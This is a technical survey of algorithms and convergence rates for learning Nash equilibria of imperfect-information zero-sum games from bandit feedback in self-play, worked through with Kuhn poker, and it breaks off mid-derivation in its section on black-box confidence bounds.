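# Learning Nash equilibria of imperfect-information zero-sum games from bandit feedback in self-play: algorithms and convergence rates

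## What does it mean to learn an equilibrium from realised rewards alone?

In an imperfect-information game, each player sees only part of the current state. In poker, for example, a player knows its own cards and the betting so far but not the other hand. The game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Solving such a game means finding a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of policies, usually randomised, such that neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone. An equilibrium policy guarantees the player an expected reward of at least a fixed number, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does.

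Anyone who knows the complete rules of a game, including the probability of every chance event, can compute an equilibrium by optimisation. Finding one without the rules is harder. Two learning algorithms play the unknown game against each other T times (self-play), and each adjusts its policy using only what happened in the games it played (bandit feedback). The term "bandit" comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, where a gambler learns only what the chosen machine paid.

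Researchers measure success by how fast the distance from equilibrium shrinks as the number of games, T, grows. Halving the distance takes four times as many games at a rate of T^(-1/2) and sixteen times as many at T^(-1/4). The rate T^(-1/4) appears in two unrelated results. Farina and Sandholm (2021) proved it as a high-probability guarantee for an algorithm that deliberately explored during play. *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Kozuno, Munos and colleagues, 2021) gave an algorithm that reaches T^(-1/2), also with high probability. The other T^(-1/4) is a limit on how fast the players' current policies can converge, as opposed to the average of all policies used so far. According to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026), results from 2025 and 2026 put the best possible rate for current policies under bandit feedback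 at T^(-1/3) in expectation and T^(-1/4) with high probability, while the average can still reach T^(-1/2).

### A small poker game

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) describes a version of poker small enough that he could write out every optimal strategy. The deck has three cards, now usually called jack, queen and king. Each player antes one unit and draws a card, and the third card stays face down. The first player then passes or bets one unit, and the betting can follow five sequences in all.

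| First player | Second player | First player again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | higher card wins 1 |
| pass | bet | pass | second player wins 1 |
| pass | bet | bet | higher card wins 2 |
| bet | pass | | first player wins 1 |
| bet | bet | | higher card wins 2 |

Passing after a bet means folding, and betting after a bet means calling. Each of the six possible deals can be followed by five betting sequences, so there are 30 possible plays.

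An information set is a set of states that a player cannot tell apart and must therefore treat alike. A first player who holds the queen at the start of a hand cannot know whether the opponent has the jack or the king, so those two states form one information set. The first player has six information sets, one for each of the three cards at the opening move and one for each card after passing and then facing a bet. The second player also has six, three after a pass and three after a bet. Each of the twelve offers two actions. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) gives general counts of 2n information sets per player and 9n(n−1) states for a deck of n cards. Three cards therefore give 54 states, 24 where a player must act and 30 where the hand has ended.

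### The game as a sequence of steps

Most of the convergence results use one formal model, the partially observable Markov game (POMG). Kozuno and colleagues formulated it for this problem, and later papers use it with small changes. A game lasts H steps and has a finite set of S hidden states. The first player, or max-player, has X information sets and A actions at each; the second, or min-player, has Y information sets and B actions at each. The max-player's policy μ gives the probability μ_h(a|x) of action a at information set x in step h, and the min-player's policy is ν.

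1. Chance draws a first state s_1 from a fixed distribution p_0.
2. At step h the max-player sees only its information set x_h and the min-player only y_h. Neither sees the state s_h.
3. The two players draw actions a_h and b_h from their policies.
4. The max-player receives a reward r_h(s_h, a_h, b_h) and the min-player receives the negative of it.
5. Chance draws the next state from p_h(·|s_h, a_h, b_h), and steps 2 to 5 repeat until step H.

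Kuhn poker fits this model with a few dummy moves added. The state consists of the two cards and the betting so far, p_0 gives each deal probability 1/6, and H is 3 because no play has more than three moves. In the model both players act at every step, but in Kuhn poker they take turns, so the player who is not on turn gets a single dummy action. A play that ends early is padded to step 3. *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2022) lets the number of actions differ between information sets, so it accommodates the dummy actions directly. If they are not counted, Kuhn poker has X = Y = 6 and A = B = 2. The theorems also assume rewards between 0 and 1. Kuhn poker's payoffs run from −2 to 2, so one adds 2 and divides by 4, which only changes the scale of the results.

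### Tree structure and perfect recall

Two assumptions make the model tractable. The first is that the states form a tree, meaning that exactly one sequence of earlier states and actions leads to each state. In Kuhn poker, for example, only one sequence leads to "queen against jack, pass, bet". A game in which different lines of play lead to the same position satisfies the assumption only if the state includes the whole history, which can make the game much larger. Games without tree structure require other methods.

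Under the second assumption, perfect recall, each player remembers everything it has seen and done. Formally, only one sequence of the player's own information sets and actions leads to each of its information sets. If the first player in Kuhn poker forgot its card after passing, its three information sets facing a bet would merge into one with three different pasts, which would violate perfect recall. With perfect recall, each player's information sets form one or more trees, which are much smaller than the tree of states. The first player in Kuhn poker has three roots, one per card. Passing at a root can lead to one further information set, while betting leads to none. The second player never acts twice, so its six information sets are all roots.

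Together the assumptions split the probability of any position into three factors:

P(s_h, a_h, b_h) = p_{1:h}(s_h) · μ_{1:h}(x_h, a_h) · ν_{1:h}(y_h, b_h).

The first factor is the product of the chance probabilities along the path, the second is the product of the max-player's action probabilities, and the third is the product of the min-player's. For example, in one play the first player holds a king and passes, the second holds a queen and bets, and the first calls. The chance factor is 1/6. The first player's factor is its probability of passing with a king times its probability of then calling, and the second player's factor is its probability of betting with a queen after a pass.

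The sequence form of a policy consists of these products μ_{1:h}. They satisfy linear constraints, since none is negative and at each information set they sum to the product for the player's action that led there. For example, if the first player holds a king and passes with probability 0.4, its products for folding and calling afterwards must sum to 0.4. The expected reward is also linear in each player's sequence-form policy when the other player's policy is fixed. Writing the reward in terms of ordinary action probabilities multiplies the player's own action probabilities together, which makes optimisation much harder.

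The sequence form also keeps the problem small, because it needs only one number per information set and action. In Kuhn's game, that is twelve numbers for each player. Kuhn first described the game by complete plans, each fixing in advance what to do in every situation, and counted 27 for the first player and 64 for the second. The number of such plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets.

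Game theorists studied these games as extensive-form games long before the POMG was introduced. Habara, Fukuda and Yamashita (2023), in *Convergence analysis and acceleration of the smoothing methods for solving extensive-form games*, give the standard description: a rooted tree whose nodes belong to player 1, player 2 or chance, with each player's nodes grouped into information sets and a payoff at every leaf. In a POMG, transition probabilities replace the chance nodes. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, note that POMGs with tree structure and perfect recall cover every perfect-recall extensive-form game that is timeable, which roughly means that the information sets of all players together fit into ordered layers. Most games of practical interest meet this condition. The algorithms require only that each player's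 own tree has such layers, which perfect recall already ensures.

### Equilibrium and the exploitability gap

Let V(μ, ν) be the max-player's expected total reward. A best response to ν is a policy that makes V as large as possible against ν; a best response to μ makes it as small as possible against μ. In a Nash equilibrium each policy is a best response to the other. The exploitability gap measures how far a pair is from that:

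Gap(μ, ν) = max over μ′ of V(μ′, ν) − min over ν′ of V(μ, ν′).

The first term is at least V(μ, ν) and the second is at most V(μ, ν), so the gap is never negative. It is zero exactly when (μ, ν) is an equilibrium. The gap is also called the duality gap or the Nash gap. A pair whose gap is at most ε is an ε-equilibrium.

As an example, suppose both players of Kuhn poker choose each of their two actions with probability 1/2 at every decision, as many learning algorithms do at the start. A first player who holds a queen can find its best reply to this opponent by comparing betting with passing. If it bets, the opponent folds half the time, and the first player wins 1. The other half of the time the opponent calls, and is equally likely to hold a jack or a king, so the wins and losses of 2 cancel. Betting is therefore worth 1/2. Passing is worth 0, because a showdown after two passes averages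 0, and so does calling if the opponent bets. The table below gives the results of the same reasoning for every card, with each gain measured from the responding player's side.

| Card held | First player's best reply | Its gain | Second player's best reply | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet | −1/2 | fold to a bet, bet after a pass | −3/4 |
| Queen | bet | 1/2 | call a bet, bet after a pass | 1/4 |
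| King | bet, or pass and then call | 3/2 | call a bet, bet after a pass | 7/4 |
| Average | | 1/2 | | 5/12 |

A best-responding first player earns 1/2 per hand, and a best-responding second player limits the first player to −5/12. The gap is 1/2 − (−5/12) = 11/12, almost a full ante per hand. This is 11/48 on the 0-to-1 scale in the theorems.

Kuhn showed that the value of the game is −1/18 per hand for the first player, who is at a disadvantage from acting first. We can use this value to split the gap between the players. Against a uniform second player, the first player can earn 1/2 instead of −1/18, so the second player's share of the gap is 5/9. Against a uniform first player, the second player can earn 5/12 instead of 1/18, so the first player's share is 13/36. The two shares add up to 11/12.

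The equilibria involve bluffing. The first player picks any number α between 0 and 1/3, bets a jack with probability α and a king with probability 3α, never opens with a queen, and calls with a queen with probability α + 1/3. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker programs that learn to exploit weak opponents, tabulates these policies by information set. The second player has only one equilibrium policy: it bets a jack after a pass and calls with a queen, each with probability 1/3, and otherwise makes the obvious move. Because the first player has many equilibrium policies, an algorithm can succeed without settling on any one of them, so most of the theory bounds the gap and leaves open which equilibrium the policies approach.

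Computing the gap requires knowing the full game, so a bandit learner cannot compute its own gap, and a theorem about its convergence bounds a quantity the learner never observes. Experimenters who know the full game can compute it. The code accompanying *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) computes it exactly for that study's games in under two minutes on ordinary hardware.

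### What the learner sees

In one possible hand of Kuhn poker, the first player draws a queen and passes, the second bets with a jack as a bluff, and the first folds and loses 1 chip.

A learner with full feedback knows the rules, all chance probabilities and the opponent's current policy, so it can compute the average value of every action at every information set without playing a hand. For example, it can work out that calling a bet with a queen wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, and how often each case occurs.

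Under bandit feedback the first player's whole record of the hand reads: queen, pass; queen facing a bet, fold; reward −1. Bai and colleagues define the feedback in just this way, as the player's own sequence of information sets, actions and rewards, without the opponent's information sets and actions or the underlying states. Fiegel and colleagues call it trajectory feedback. The bet itself is visible, because it is part of the information set in which the first player folded. The jack is not, and neither is the 2 that calling would have won. Even a call reveals only what the reward implies. A player who calls with a queen and loses 2 can infer a king, while one who calls with a king and wins 2 learns nothing about which lower card it beat. (In a card room the players would turn their hands over at that point; the formal model has no such rule.)

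A third kind of learner also sees the opponent's actions or the hidden state, so its record of the hand includes the jack. Methods that estimate the game before solving it often need this information to estimate the transitions between hidden states. The distinction also matters in matrix games, which have no hidden state and last one step, with both players choosing at once and a payoff following. A plain bandit learner in these games sees its own action and the payoff, while a better-informed one also sees the opponent's action. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence* and *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) both study whether this extra observation speeds up the convergence of the current policies. The T^(-1/4) limit quoted above depends on players not seeing each other's actions. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback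 using the log-barrier* (2026) states it for players who do not know the game and may not tell each other their actions.

The kind of feedback a self-play learner can get depends on its simulator. One program runs both players, so self-play itself does not prevent it from reading both hands. If the simulator's code lets the program list every state with its probabilities, full feedback is available. If the simulator only keeps a log of the cards, the learner gets the third kind. If it only starts new games and reports to each player what that player would see, the learner gets bandit feedback. Fiegel and colleagues note that in some applications the learner has no access to the transitions and cannot start the game from a state of its choice.

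Researchers also restrict themselves to bandit feedback when more is available. One reason is to save computation time. A full pass over the game takes time proportional to S, and even if the algorithm samples the chance events and the opponent's moves, trying all of its own actions still takes time of order X + Y. The algorithm of Kozuno and colleagues processes only the information sets that came up in the last game, which takes time of order HA. The other reason is that a player who learns from its own trajectory alone can face any opponent. Their bound on the max-player's regret, meaning how much more the best fixed policy would have earned than the policies it played, holds even if an adversary chooses a new opponent policy and a new game every time. Such an algorithm is uncoupled, meaning that each player updates from its own observations, without learning the other's actions or policy.

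### Known structure and known probabilities

Papers on bandit feedback often assume that the algorithm "knows the structure" of the game, which is a much weaker assumption than knowing the probabilities. Bai and colleagues use "structure" to mean only which information sets can follow each information set and action. For example, the first player in Kuhn poker knows that after passing with a king it may have to act once more, still holding the king, and that after betting it will not act again. The structure does not include how often chance deals a king, how often the opponent bets or the payoff at each ending. Kozuno and colleagues include the tree of hidden states as well as the trees of information sets, so an algorithm that needs the structure in their sense may need to know considerably more.

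An algorithm uses the tree's structure to plan its exploration. If one action leads to a thousand further information sets and another to two, choosing them equally often leaves most of the thousand nearly unvisited. A learner that can count the information sets that follow each action can correct for this. Bai and colleagues consider knowing the structure a mild requirement, since one traversal of the tree is enough to extract it. That is fair for a game one can enumerate, but the requirement is a real restriction when the game is too large to traverse even once, or when the simulator only plays games from the start. For this reason, Fiegel and colleagues sort algorithms by whether they are "structure-free". The algorithm of Kozuno and colleagues is structure-free, since it needs only the legal actions at each information set it reaches, plus bounds on A, B and H to tune its step size.

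Even if a player knew the chance probabilities, it could not tell from them alone what it will face, because its opponent is learning too. Suppose the first player passes with a queen. It meets a bet half the time against the uniform second player, but two times in three against the equilibrium policy, which always bets with a king and bets one time in three with a jack. The first player's odds of moving from one information set to the next therefore change with the opponent's policy, although the deck and the legal moves stay the same.

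### The benchmark: solving a known game

When the full game is known, the oldest efficient way to find an equilibrium is to write the game in sequence form and solve the resulting linear program, which Kozuno and colleagues describe as efficient for games of moderate size. First-order methods improve both policies step by step along the gradient of the expected reward. Kozuno and colleagues give their rate as (X + Y)/T after T iterations, up to logarithmic factors and powers of H. The constant can be large. For the excessive gap technique, a first-order method, Habara and colleagues prove a 1/T bound that grows with the square of a measure of the game's size, improving on an earlier bound that grew with the cube. For large games, researchers have mostly used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which minimises a separate local regret at every information set and relies on the fact that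 low regret for both players brings their average policies close to equilibrium. Its guaranteed rate is slower, at (X√A + Y√B)/√T up to logarithmic factors. The variant CFR+ has the same worst-case order in T, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts its observed rate at about 1/T. In 2015, researchers used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, a game with 3.16 × 10^17 states. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, proved a 1/T rate for the average policies of a new algorithm from the same family in matrix games. They proved the same rate for the algorithm used within CFR, in extensive-form games that have an equilibrium giving every action positive probability. Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, obtained the same order with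 one evaluation of the game per update instead of two, again under a condition on the extensive-form game.

T counts different things in these rates and in bandit rates, so the two are not directly comparable. An iteration of a full-information method typically passes over the whole tree, which in Kuhn poker means all 30 plays. Under bandit feedback, T counts single games, and each game shows a player one path. The full-information bounds above also hold with certainty, because those methods compute exact averages instead of sampling. A bandit learner's results depend on chance, so its bounds are stated either in expectation or with high probability. A bound in expectation limits the average gap over runs of the algorithm. A high-probability bound limits the gap in a single run, except with a small probability δ fixed in advance. The high-probability bound is stronger, because an algorithm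 can satisfy a bound in expectation and still do far worse than that bound in a noticeable share of its runs.

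## Why does low regret for both players give an equilibrium?

A bandit learner cannot compute its exploitability gap, but it can run an algorithm with a proven bound on its regret against any opponent. If both players do this in self-play, the gap of their average policies equals the sum of their regrets divided by T. To prove convergence to equilibrium, it is therefore enough to bound each player's regret separately.

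Suppose the players use the policies μ^1, …, μ^T and ν^1, …, ν^T in games 1 to T. A player's regret is how much better it would have done by playing the best single policy in every game, against the same opponent policies:

R_max = max over μ′ of Σ_t [V(μ′, ν^t) − V(μ^t, ν^t)]

R_min = max over ν′ of Σ_t [V(μ^t, ν^t) − V(μ^t, ν′)]

The comparison leaves the opponent's policies as they were, although a learning opponent would have reacted to μ′ by playing differently.

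Two Kuhn poker players who always choose uniformly at random have large regrets. The first player earns 1/8 per hand on average, while its best reply would earn 1/2, so its regret grows by 3/8 per hand. The second player could have held the first to −5/12, so its regret grows by 1/8 + 5/12 = 13/24 per hand. A learning algorithm's regret must grow more slowly than linearly. For example, if its regret after T games is 2√T, then after a million games its regret is 2,000, or 0.002 per game.

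### Each player faces a linear problem

The proof depends on the sequence form, which represents a player's strategy by the products of that player's own action probabilities along each path. The sequence form turns a zero-sum game into a linear program whose size is linear in the size of the game tree. In *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, von Stengel credits this result to Romanovskii (1961) and to his own 1996 work.

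A first player in Kuhn poker who holds a king shows why the products help. Let p be its probability of passing and c its probability of calling if the opponent then bets. Against a uniform opponent, its expected reward is

3/2 − (3/2)p + (3/2)pc.

The last term multiplies two of the player's own choices. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, writes out part of the payoff for the full game of Kuhn poker and attributes the problem's non-convexity in the action probabilities to the same kind of product.

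In sequence form the player chooses four numbers: w_bet = 1 − p, w_pass = p, w_call = pc and w_fold = p(1 − c). The same reward becomes

(3/2)w_bet + (1/2)w_pass + w_call − (1/2)w_fold.

Each coefficient depends only on the cards and the opponent's strategy. For example, the coefficient of w_call is 1 because the opponent bets half the time and calling with a king then wins 2.

The same rearrangement works in any game with tree structure and perfect recall. It is convenient to count losses, 1 minus the reward at each step, so that low numbers are good. For the max-player in game t, the loss of action a at information set x in step h is

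ℓ^t_h(x, a) = Σ p_{1:h}(s) · ν^t_{1:h}(y(s), b) · (1 − r_h(s, a, b)),

where the sum runs over the states s in x and the opponent's actions b, and y(s) is the information set that the opponent sees in state s. The player's own probabilities do not appear. Write ⟨μ, ℓ^t⟩ for the sum of all products μ_{1:h}(x, a) · ℓ^t_h(x, a). Then V(μ, ν^t) = H − ⟨μ, ℓ^t⟩, and the regret is

R_max = max over μ′ of Σ_t ⟨μ^t − μ′, ℓ^t⟩.

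This is a standard problem called online linear optimisation. In each round, a learner picks a point from a fixed polytope, here the set of sequence-form policies. The round then produces a loss vector, and the learner's loss is the sum of the products of matching entries in the point and the vector. Many algorithms keep regret low for every sequence of loss vectors, including one picked by an adversary. Farina (2024), in *Learning in extensive-form games*, notes that the sequence form extends all of these results to games like poker. When an opponent learns, the player's probabilities of moving from one information set to the next change, but this only changes the loss vector between games, which the algorithms already allow for.

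### From two regrets to one gap

To prove the identity, add the two regrets. Because the game is zero-sum, V(μ^t, ν^t) enters one regret with a minus sign and the other with a plus sign, so it cancels:

R_max + R_min = max over μ′ of Σ_t V(μ′, ν^t) − min over ν′ of Σ_t V(μ^t, ν′).

Now divide by T. Let μ̄ and ν̄ be the averages of the players' policies in sequence form. Since V is linear in each player's sequence form, the average of V(μ′, ν^t) over all T games is V(μ′, ν̄), and the average of V(μ^t, ν′) is V(μ̄, ν′). Therefore

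(R_max + R_min)/T = max over μ′ of V(μ′, ν̄) − min over ν′ of V(μ̄, ν′) = Gap(μ̄, ν̄).

For example, the regrets per hand of the two uniform players add up to 3/8 + 13/24 = 11/12, which is the gap of the uniform pair.

Kozuno and colleagues call the theorem folklore, and *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* (2020) uses it with sequence-form averages to find equilibria. The theorem also implies that the sum of the two regrets is never negative, although one player's regret can be negative if that player adapts well to a changing opponent.

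The proof doesn't assume anything about how the players chose their policies, or that they played those policies while learning. In one of the algorithms of Bai and colleagues, each player gathers data with policies that explore for some or all of the steps of a game, but the algorithm averages the player's current policies without that exploration. They put "regret" in quotation marks here because the bound doesn't cover what the player loses while exploring. That loss doesn't matter for finding an equilibrium in self-play, but it would matter to someone playing a real opponent for money.

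Both regrets must, however, refer to the same pair of policies in each round. Many full-information solvers instead update the players in turn, so the second player responds to the first player's newest policy and the terms V(μ^t, ν^t) no longer cancel. Columbia University's *AI, Games, and Markets* derives the corrected bound, with one extra term, the average change in the first player's loss against the opponent's policy of that round when the first player updates. An update usually improves a player's result against the policy it has just faced, so the extra term is usually negative, which tightens the bound. In the book's experiments on random matrix games, taking turns made several methods with a guaranteed rate of 1/√T about as fast as mirror prox, an optimisation method with a guaranteed rate of 1/T.

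The identity holds in every run, so if each player's regret bound fails with probability at most δ/2, the bound on the gap fails with probability at most δ. For bounds in expectation, the expected gap equals the expected regret against the fixed policy that turned out best in each run. Some bandit papers bound only the expected regret against a policy chosen before the run. That quantity is smaller, so bounding it does not bound the expected gap.

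### Averaging policies correctly

The identity holds when policies are averaged in sequence form. Averaging the action probabilities at each information set separately gives a different policy. Suppose a player first goes left or right, and after going left chooses between a and another action. One policy goes left with probability 0.9 and then always plays a, and another goes left with probability 0.1 and then never plays a.

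| | First policy | Second policy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product for left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Product for left, then a | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Probability of a after left | 1 | 0 | 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 |

The correct average plays a with probability 0.9. The naive average of 1 and 0 is 0.5, which gives the second policy as much say as the first about a position that it seldom reaches. In general, the average policy is

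μ̄_h(a|x) = Σ_t μ^t_{1:h}(x, a) / Σ_t μ^t_{1:h−1}(x),

where μ^t_{1:h−1}(x) is the product for the player's actions leading up to x. The formula weights each policy by how readily it plays towards x. If no policy ever does so, the denominator is zero and any choice will do; Kozuno and colleagues use the uniform one. Dividing one product by another to recover an action probability relies on perfect recall, as von Stengel points out, because only then does a single sequence of the player's own moves lead to x.

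The naive average of two best replies can fail to be a best reply. In Kuhn poker, a first player holding a king against a uniform opponent has two best replies, each worth 3/2: always bet, or always pass and then call any bet. The first policy never faces a bet, so it could specify folding to one without changing its value. In that case, the naive average passes half the time and then folds to half of the bets it faces, which is worth only 9/8. The correct average also passes half the time but always calls afterwards, so it is still worth 3/2.

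Every game adds a term to the average at every information set, but Kozuno and colleagues compute the average exactly without updating every set after each game. Their algorithm changes the policy at an information set only when a game passes through it, so between visits the action probabilities there stay constant and only the product of probabilities leading up to it varies. The program stores a running sum for each information set it has visited. On the next visit, it looks up how much the sum for the preceding action has grown since the previous visit and multiplies that growth by the current action probabilities. This adds work of order HA per game and needs memory only for the information sets visited so far. Another way to play the average is to draw one of the T past policies at random before each game and follow it to the end, but that requires storing all of them.

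The weights can differ between rounds. In the Columbia experiments, weighting the policy from round t in proportion to t made two of the full-information methods roughly ten times more accurate.

### Estimating the losses from one game

An algorithm for online linear optimisation normally receives the whole vector ℓ^t after each round. That vector has XA entries, and a single game passes through only H of them. Under bandit feedback the learner has to fill in the rest with an estimate. Importance sampling divides each observed loss by the player's own probability of taking the path to it:

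ℓ̂^t_h(x, a) = (1 − r^t_h) / μ^t_{1:h}(x, a) if game t passed through x and a, and 0 otherwise.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Before game t starts, both policies are already fixed. The game then reaches state s with actions a and b with probability p_{1:h}(s) · μ^t_{1:h}(x, a) · ν^t_{1:h}(y(s), b). Multiplying by the estimated loss and adding up gives

E[ℓ̂^t_h(x, a)] = Σ p_{1:h}(s) · μ^t_{1:h}(x, a) · ν^t_{1:h}(y(s), b) · (1 − r_h(s, a, b)) / μ^t_{1:h}(x, a) = ℓ^t_h(x, a),

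because the player's own probability cancels. The player never has to know the other two factors, since chance and the opponent produce each situation with the right frequency during play. This is why a learner can do without a model of the game and without seeing its opponent's actions. It does need a positive probability for every path, because the estimate for a path that it never plays is always zero.

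The average of the squared estimate, however, keeps a factor of 1/μ^t_{1:h}(x, a), because squaring puts μ^t_{1:h}(x, a) in the denominator twice and the probability of observing the loss cancels it only once. The variance therefore grows in inverse proportion to the probability of playing the path.

In Kuhn poker, for example, folding a king to a bet gives a payoff of −1, which is 1/4 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the observed loss is 3/4. Against a uniform opponent, the probability that the player holds a king and would face a bet after passing is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, so the true entry in the loss vector is 1/6 × 3/4 = 1/8. The table shows the estimate for three policies that pass and then fold a king with different probabilities.

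| Probability of passing, then folding | Estimate when it happens | How often it happens | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 | 1 game in 24 | 1/8 | 0.6 |
| 1/100 | 75 | 1 game in 600 | 1/8 | 3.1 |
| 1/10,000 | 7,500 | 1 game in 60,000 | 1/8 | 30.6 |

Small probabilities are unavoidable in longer games. A uniform policy over three actions at each of ten steps plays any given path with probability 1/59,049. Learning makes the problem worse, because the algorithm plays an action less often after poor results, and its later estimates for that action become noisier.

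The noise affects the two terms of the regret differently. The estimated loss of the player's own policy, ⟨μ^t, ℓ̂^t⟩, is never more than H, because each large estimate is multiplied by the small probability that made it large. The estimated loss of a competing policy μ′ has no such limit if μ′ often plays a path that μ^t rarely plays. These errors average out over many runs, so importance sampling can still give good bounds in expectation. They may not average out in a single run, and Fiegel and colleagues say this variance is why the plain estimate fails to give acceptable high-probability bounds. A learner can keep the probabilities from becoming too small by exploring deliberately, but the bad actions it tries then add to its regret. Implicit exploration instead adds a small constant to the divisor, which slightly biases the estimate.

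### From regret to the number of games

Papers in this field state their results as a regret, as a gap or as the number of games needed for a gap of ε. The identity converts between the three. If the two regrets add up to C·T^α, where C stands for the size of the game and other constants, the gap is C·T^(α−1), which falls to ε after T = (C/ε)^(1/(1−α)) games. The last two columns of the table take C = 1.

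| Sum of regrets | Gap of the average policies | Games for a gap of ε | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C·T^(-1) | C/ε | 10 | 100 |
| C·T^(1/2) | C·T^(-1/2) | C²/ε² | 100 | 10^4 |
| C·T^(3/4) | C·T^(-1/4) | C⁴/ε⁴ | 10^4 | 10^8 |

The first row is for the fastest full-information methods, where T counts passes over the game. The other two rows are relevant to bandit feedback. A gap of 0.01 amounts to 0.04 antes per hand in Kuhn poker. A simulator that plays a thousand hands a second takes ten seconds to play 10^4 hands and almost 28 hours to play 10^8.

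This conversion applies only to average policies. The T^(-1/4) limit on the players' current policies holds even for algorithms whose regret grows only as T^(1/2), so it does not come from a regret of T^(3/4).

The constant C matters as much as the exponent, because T grows with the same power of C as of 1/ε. Kozuno and colleagues bound the max-player's regret by X√(AT), up to logarithmic factors and powers of H, so C is X√A + Y√B. For Kuhn poker this is about 17, and C² is 288. Reaching a gap of 0.01 then takes about 2.9 million games, compared with 10^4 if C were 1, again ignoring logarithmic factors and powers of H. With the same C, regret of order T^(3/4) would mean about 8 × 10^12 games.

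## What do methods that build a model of the game achieve?

A model-based learner counts the chance outcomes in all games so far, estimates the game from those counts, and solves the estimated game with a full-information method. By contrast, an importance-sampled loss estimate uses data from a single game, and most of its entries are zero. In self-play the program chooses both players' policies, so it has to learn only the chance probabilities and the payoffs. In Kuhn poker these are the probabilities of six deals and the payoffs of 30 endings.

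The program has to see both cards after each hand to count deals. This is more information than strict bandit feedback provides, although later papers list these methods alongside bandit algorithms. The two main algorithms also control both players together, so their guarantees hold in self-play but don't cover a player who faces an arbitrary opponent.

### Sampling a game from a posterior

Zhou, Li and Zhu (2020), in *Posterior Sampling for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible games, and use Bayes' rule to update it to a posterior as results come in. Suppose all sets of probabilities for the six deals in Kuhn poker are equally likely under the prior. If one deal then comes up 14 times in 60 hands, its average probability under the posterior is 15/66. Games drawn at random from the posterior differ widely at first, but come to resemble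 the true game with more data.

Their algorithm, CFR-PSRL, plays two games per episode. Episode t has five steps.

1. Draw a complete game d_t from the posterior.
2. Use the full-information method CFR to obtain policies μ^t and ν^t with low regret over the games drawn so far.
3. Draw a second game d̃_t and compute an exploring policy for each player. For the max-player it is the policy μ that maximises Σ_k [V(μ, ν^k; d̃_t) − V(μ, ν^k; d_k)], where k runs from 1 to t and V(·; d) is the expected reward in game d.
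4. Play one real game with the max-player's exploring policy against ν^t, and another with μ^t against the min-player's exploring policy.
5. Update the posterior with both results.

The output is the average of the CFR policies, without the exploring ones.

Step 3 addresses a weakness of playing only μ^t against ν^t. If the model underestimates the value of a branch, policies trained on the model avoid that branch, so their games never correct the error, even though a best-responding opponent could still go there. The exploring policy favors deviations that have a much higher value under a fresh draw from the posterior than under the earlier draws. It therefore visits parts of the game where the model is uncertain and the uncertainty affects the gap.

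The proof splits the gap into CFR's regret in the drawn games and the error from using drawn games in place of the true one. Given the data, the true game and a fresh draw have the same distribution. On average, the exploring policy therefore finds as large a discrepancy as the best deviation in the true game would. The estimate at a chance node visited n times is off by about 1/√n, and adding these errors up gives

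E[Gap] = O( [(ξ_1 + ξ_2)√A + √(Z ln(ZT)) + √(C·D·A·ln(CT))] / √T ).

Here Z is the number of endings, C the number of chance nodes, D the largest number of chance moves in one play of the game, and A the largest number of options at any node, including chance nodes. The parameters ξ_1 and ξ_2 come from CFR. Under mild assumptions, each lies between the square root of the player's number of information sets and that number.

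The expectation is over both the algorithm's randomness and the choice of game, which must be drawn from the algorithm's prior. The guarantee therefore holds only on average over games, and the gap can be large in any particular game to which the prior gives little weight. A continuous prior, for example, gives zero weight to the exact probabilities of a standard deck. The algorithm must also know the full tree of states in advance, because the prior assigns distributions to its nodes.

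Zhou and colleagues tested CFR-PSRL on trees taken from Leduc poker, a small game with one private card per player and one shared card. They generated 20 games on each of two trees, with 9,435 and 34,776 histories, by replacing the chance probabilities and payoffs with random draws from the algorithm's prior. Over 10,000 episodes, CFR-PSRL reduced exploitability faster than random play did. The version that played μ^t against ν^t made no progress, and a model-free form of CFR did poorly. The prior was correct in these tests, as the theorem requires, so they don't show what happens when it is wrong.

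### Bounding an unknown game from above and below

Zhang and Sandholm (2020; later papers cite the 2021 conference version), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, replace the prior with confidence bounds. Their program doesn't need the game tree in advance. The simulator starts every game from the beginning, and at each node reached it gives the legal actions, the nodes they lead to and a range containing every payoff reachable from there. In Kuhn poker, the range from −2 to 2 would be valid at every node.

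The program stores the part of the tree it has explored. An unexplored branch becomes a leaf with a range in place of a payoff. At each explored chance node the program uses the observed frequencies, then adds or subtracts a margin of ρ times the width of the payoff range, with

ρ = √( (k ln 2 + ln(2t²C)) / (2n) ).

Here k is the number of outcomes at the node, n is the number of visits to it, t is the number of games played so far, and C is the number of chance nodes found. Adding the margins and taking the top of every range gives an upper game, while subtracting them and taking the bottom gives a lower game. Each round then has three steps.

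1. Solve the upper game and the lower game exactly, for example by linear programming.
2. Play one real game in which each player is optimistic. The max-player uses its equilibrium policy μ⁺ from the upper game, and the min-player uses its equilibrium policy ν⁻ from the lower game.
3. Add the new nodes to the tree and update the frequencies and margins.

The algorithm returns pessimistic policies, taking the max-player's from the lower game and the min-player's from the upper game. If the bounds are correct, the max-player's policy guarantees at least the lower game's value, and the min-player's policy limits the max-player to at most the upper game's value. The gap of the pair is therefore at most the difference between the two values, ε_t.

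Optimistic play makes ε_t shrink. Replacing the min-player's equilibrium policy in the upper game with ν⁻ can only raise the reward there, and replacing the max-player's in the lower game with μ⁺ can only lower it. Hence

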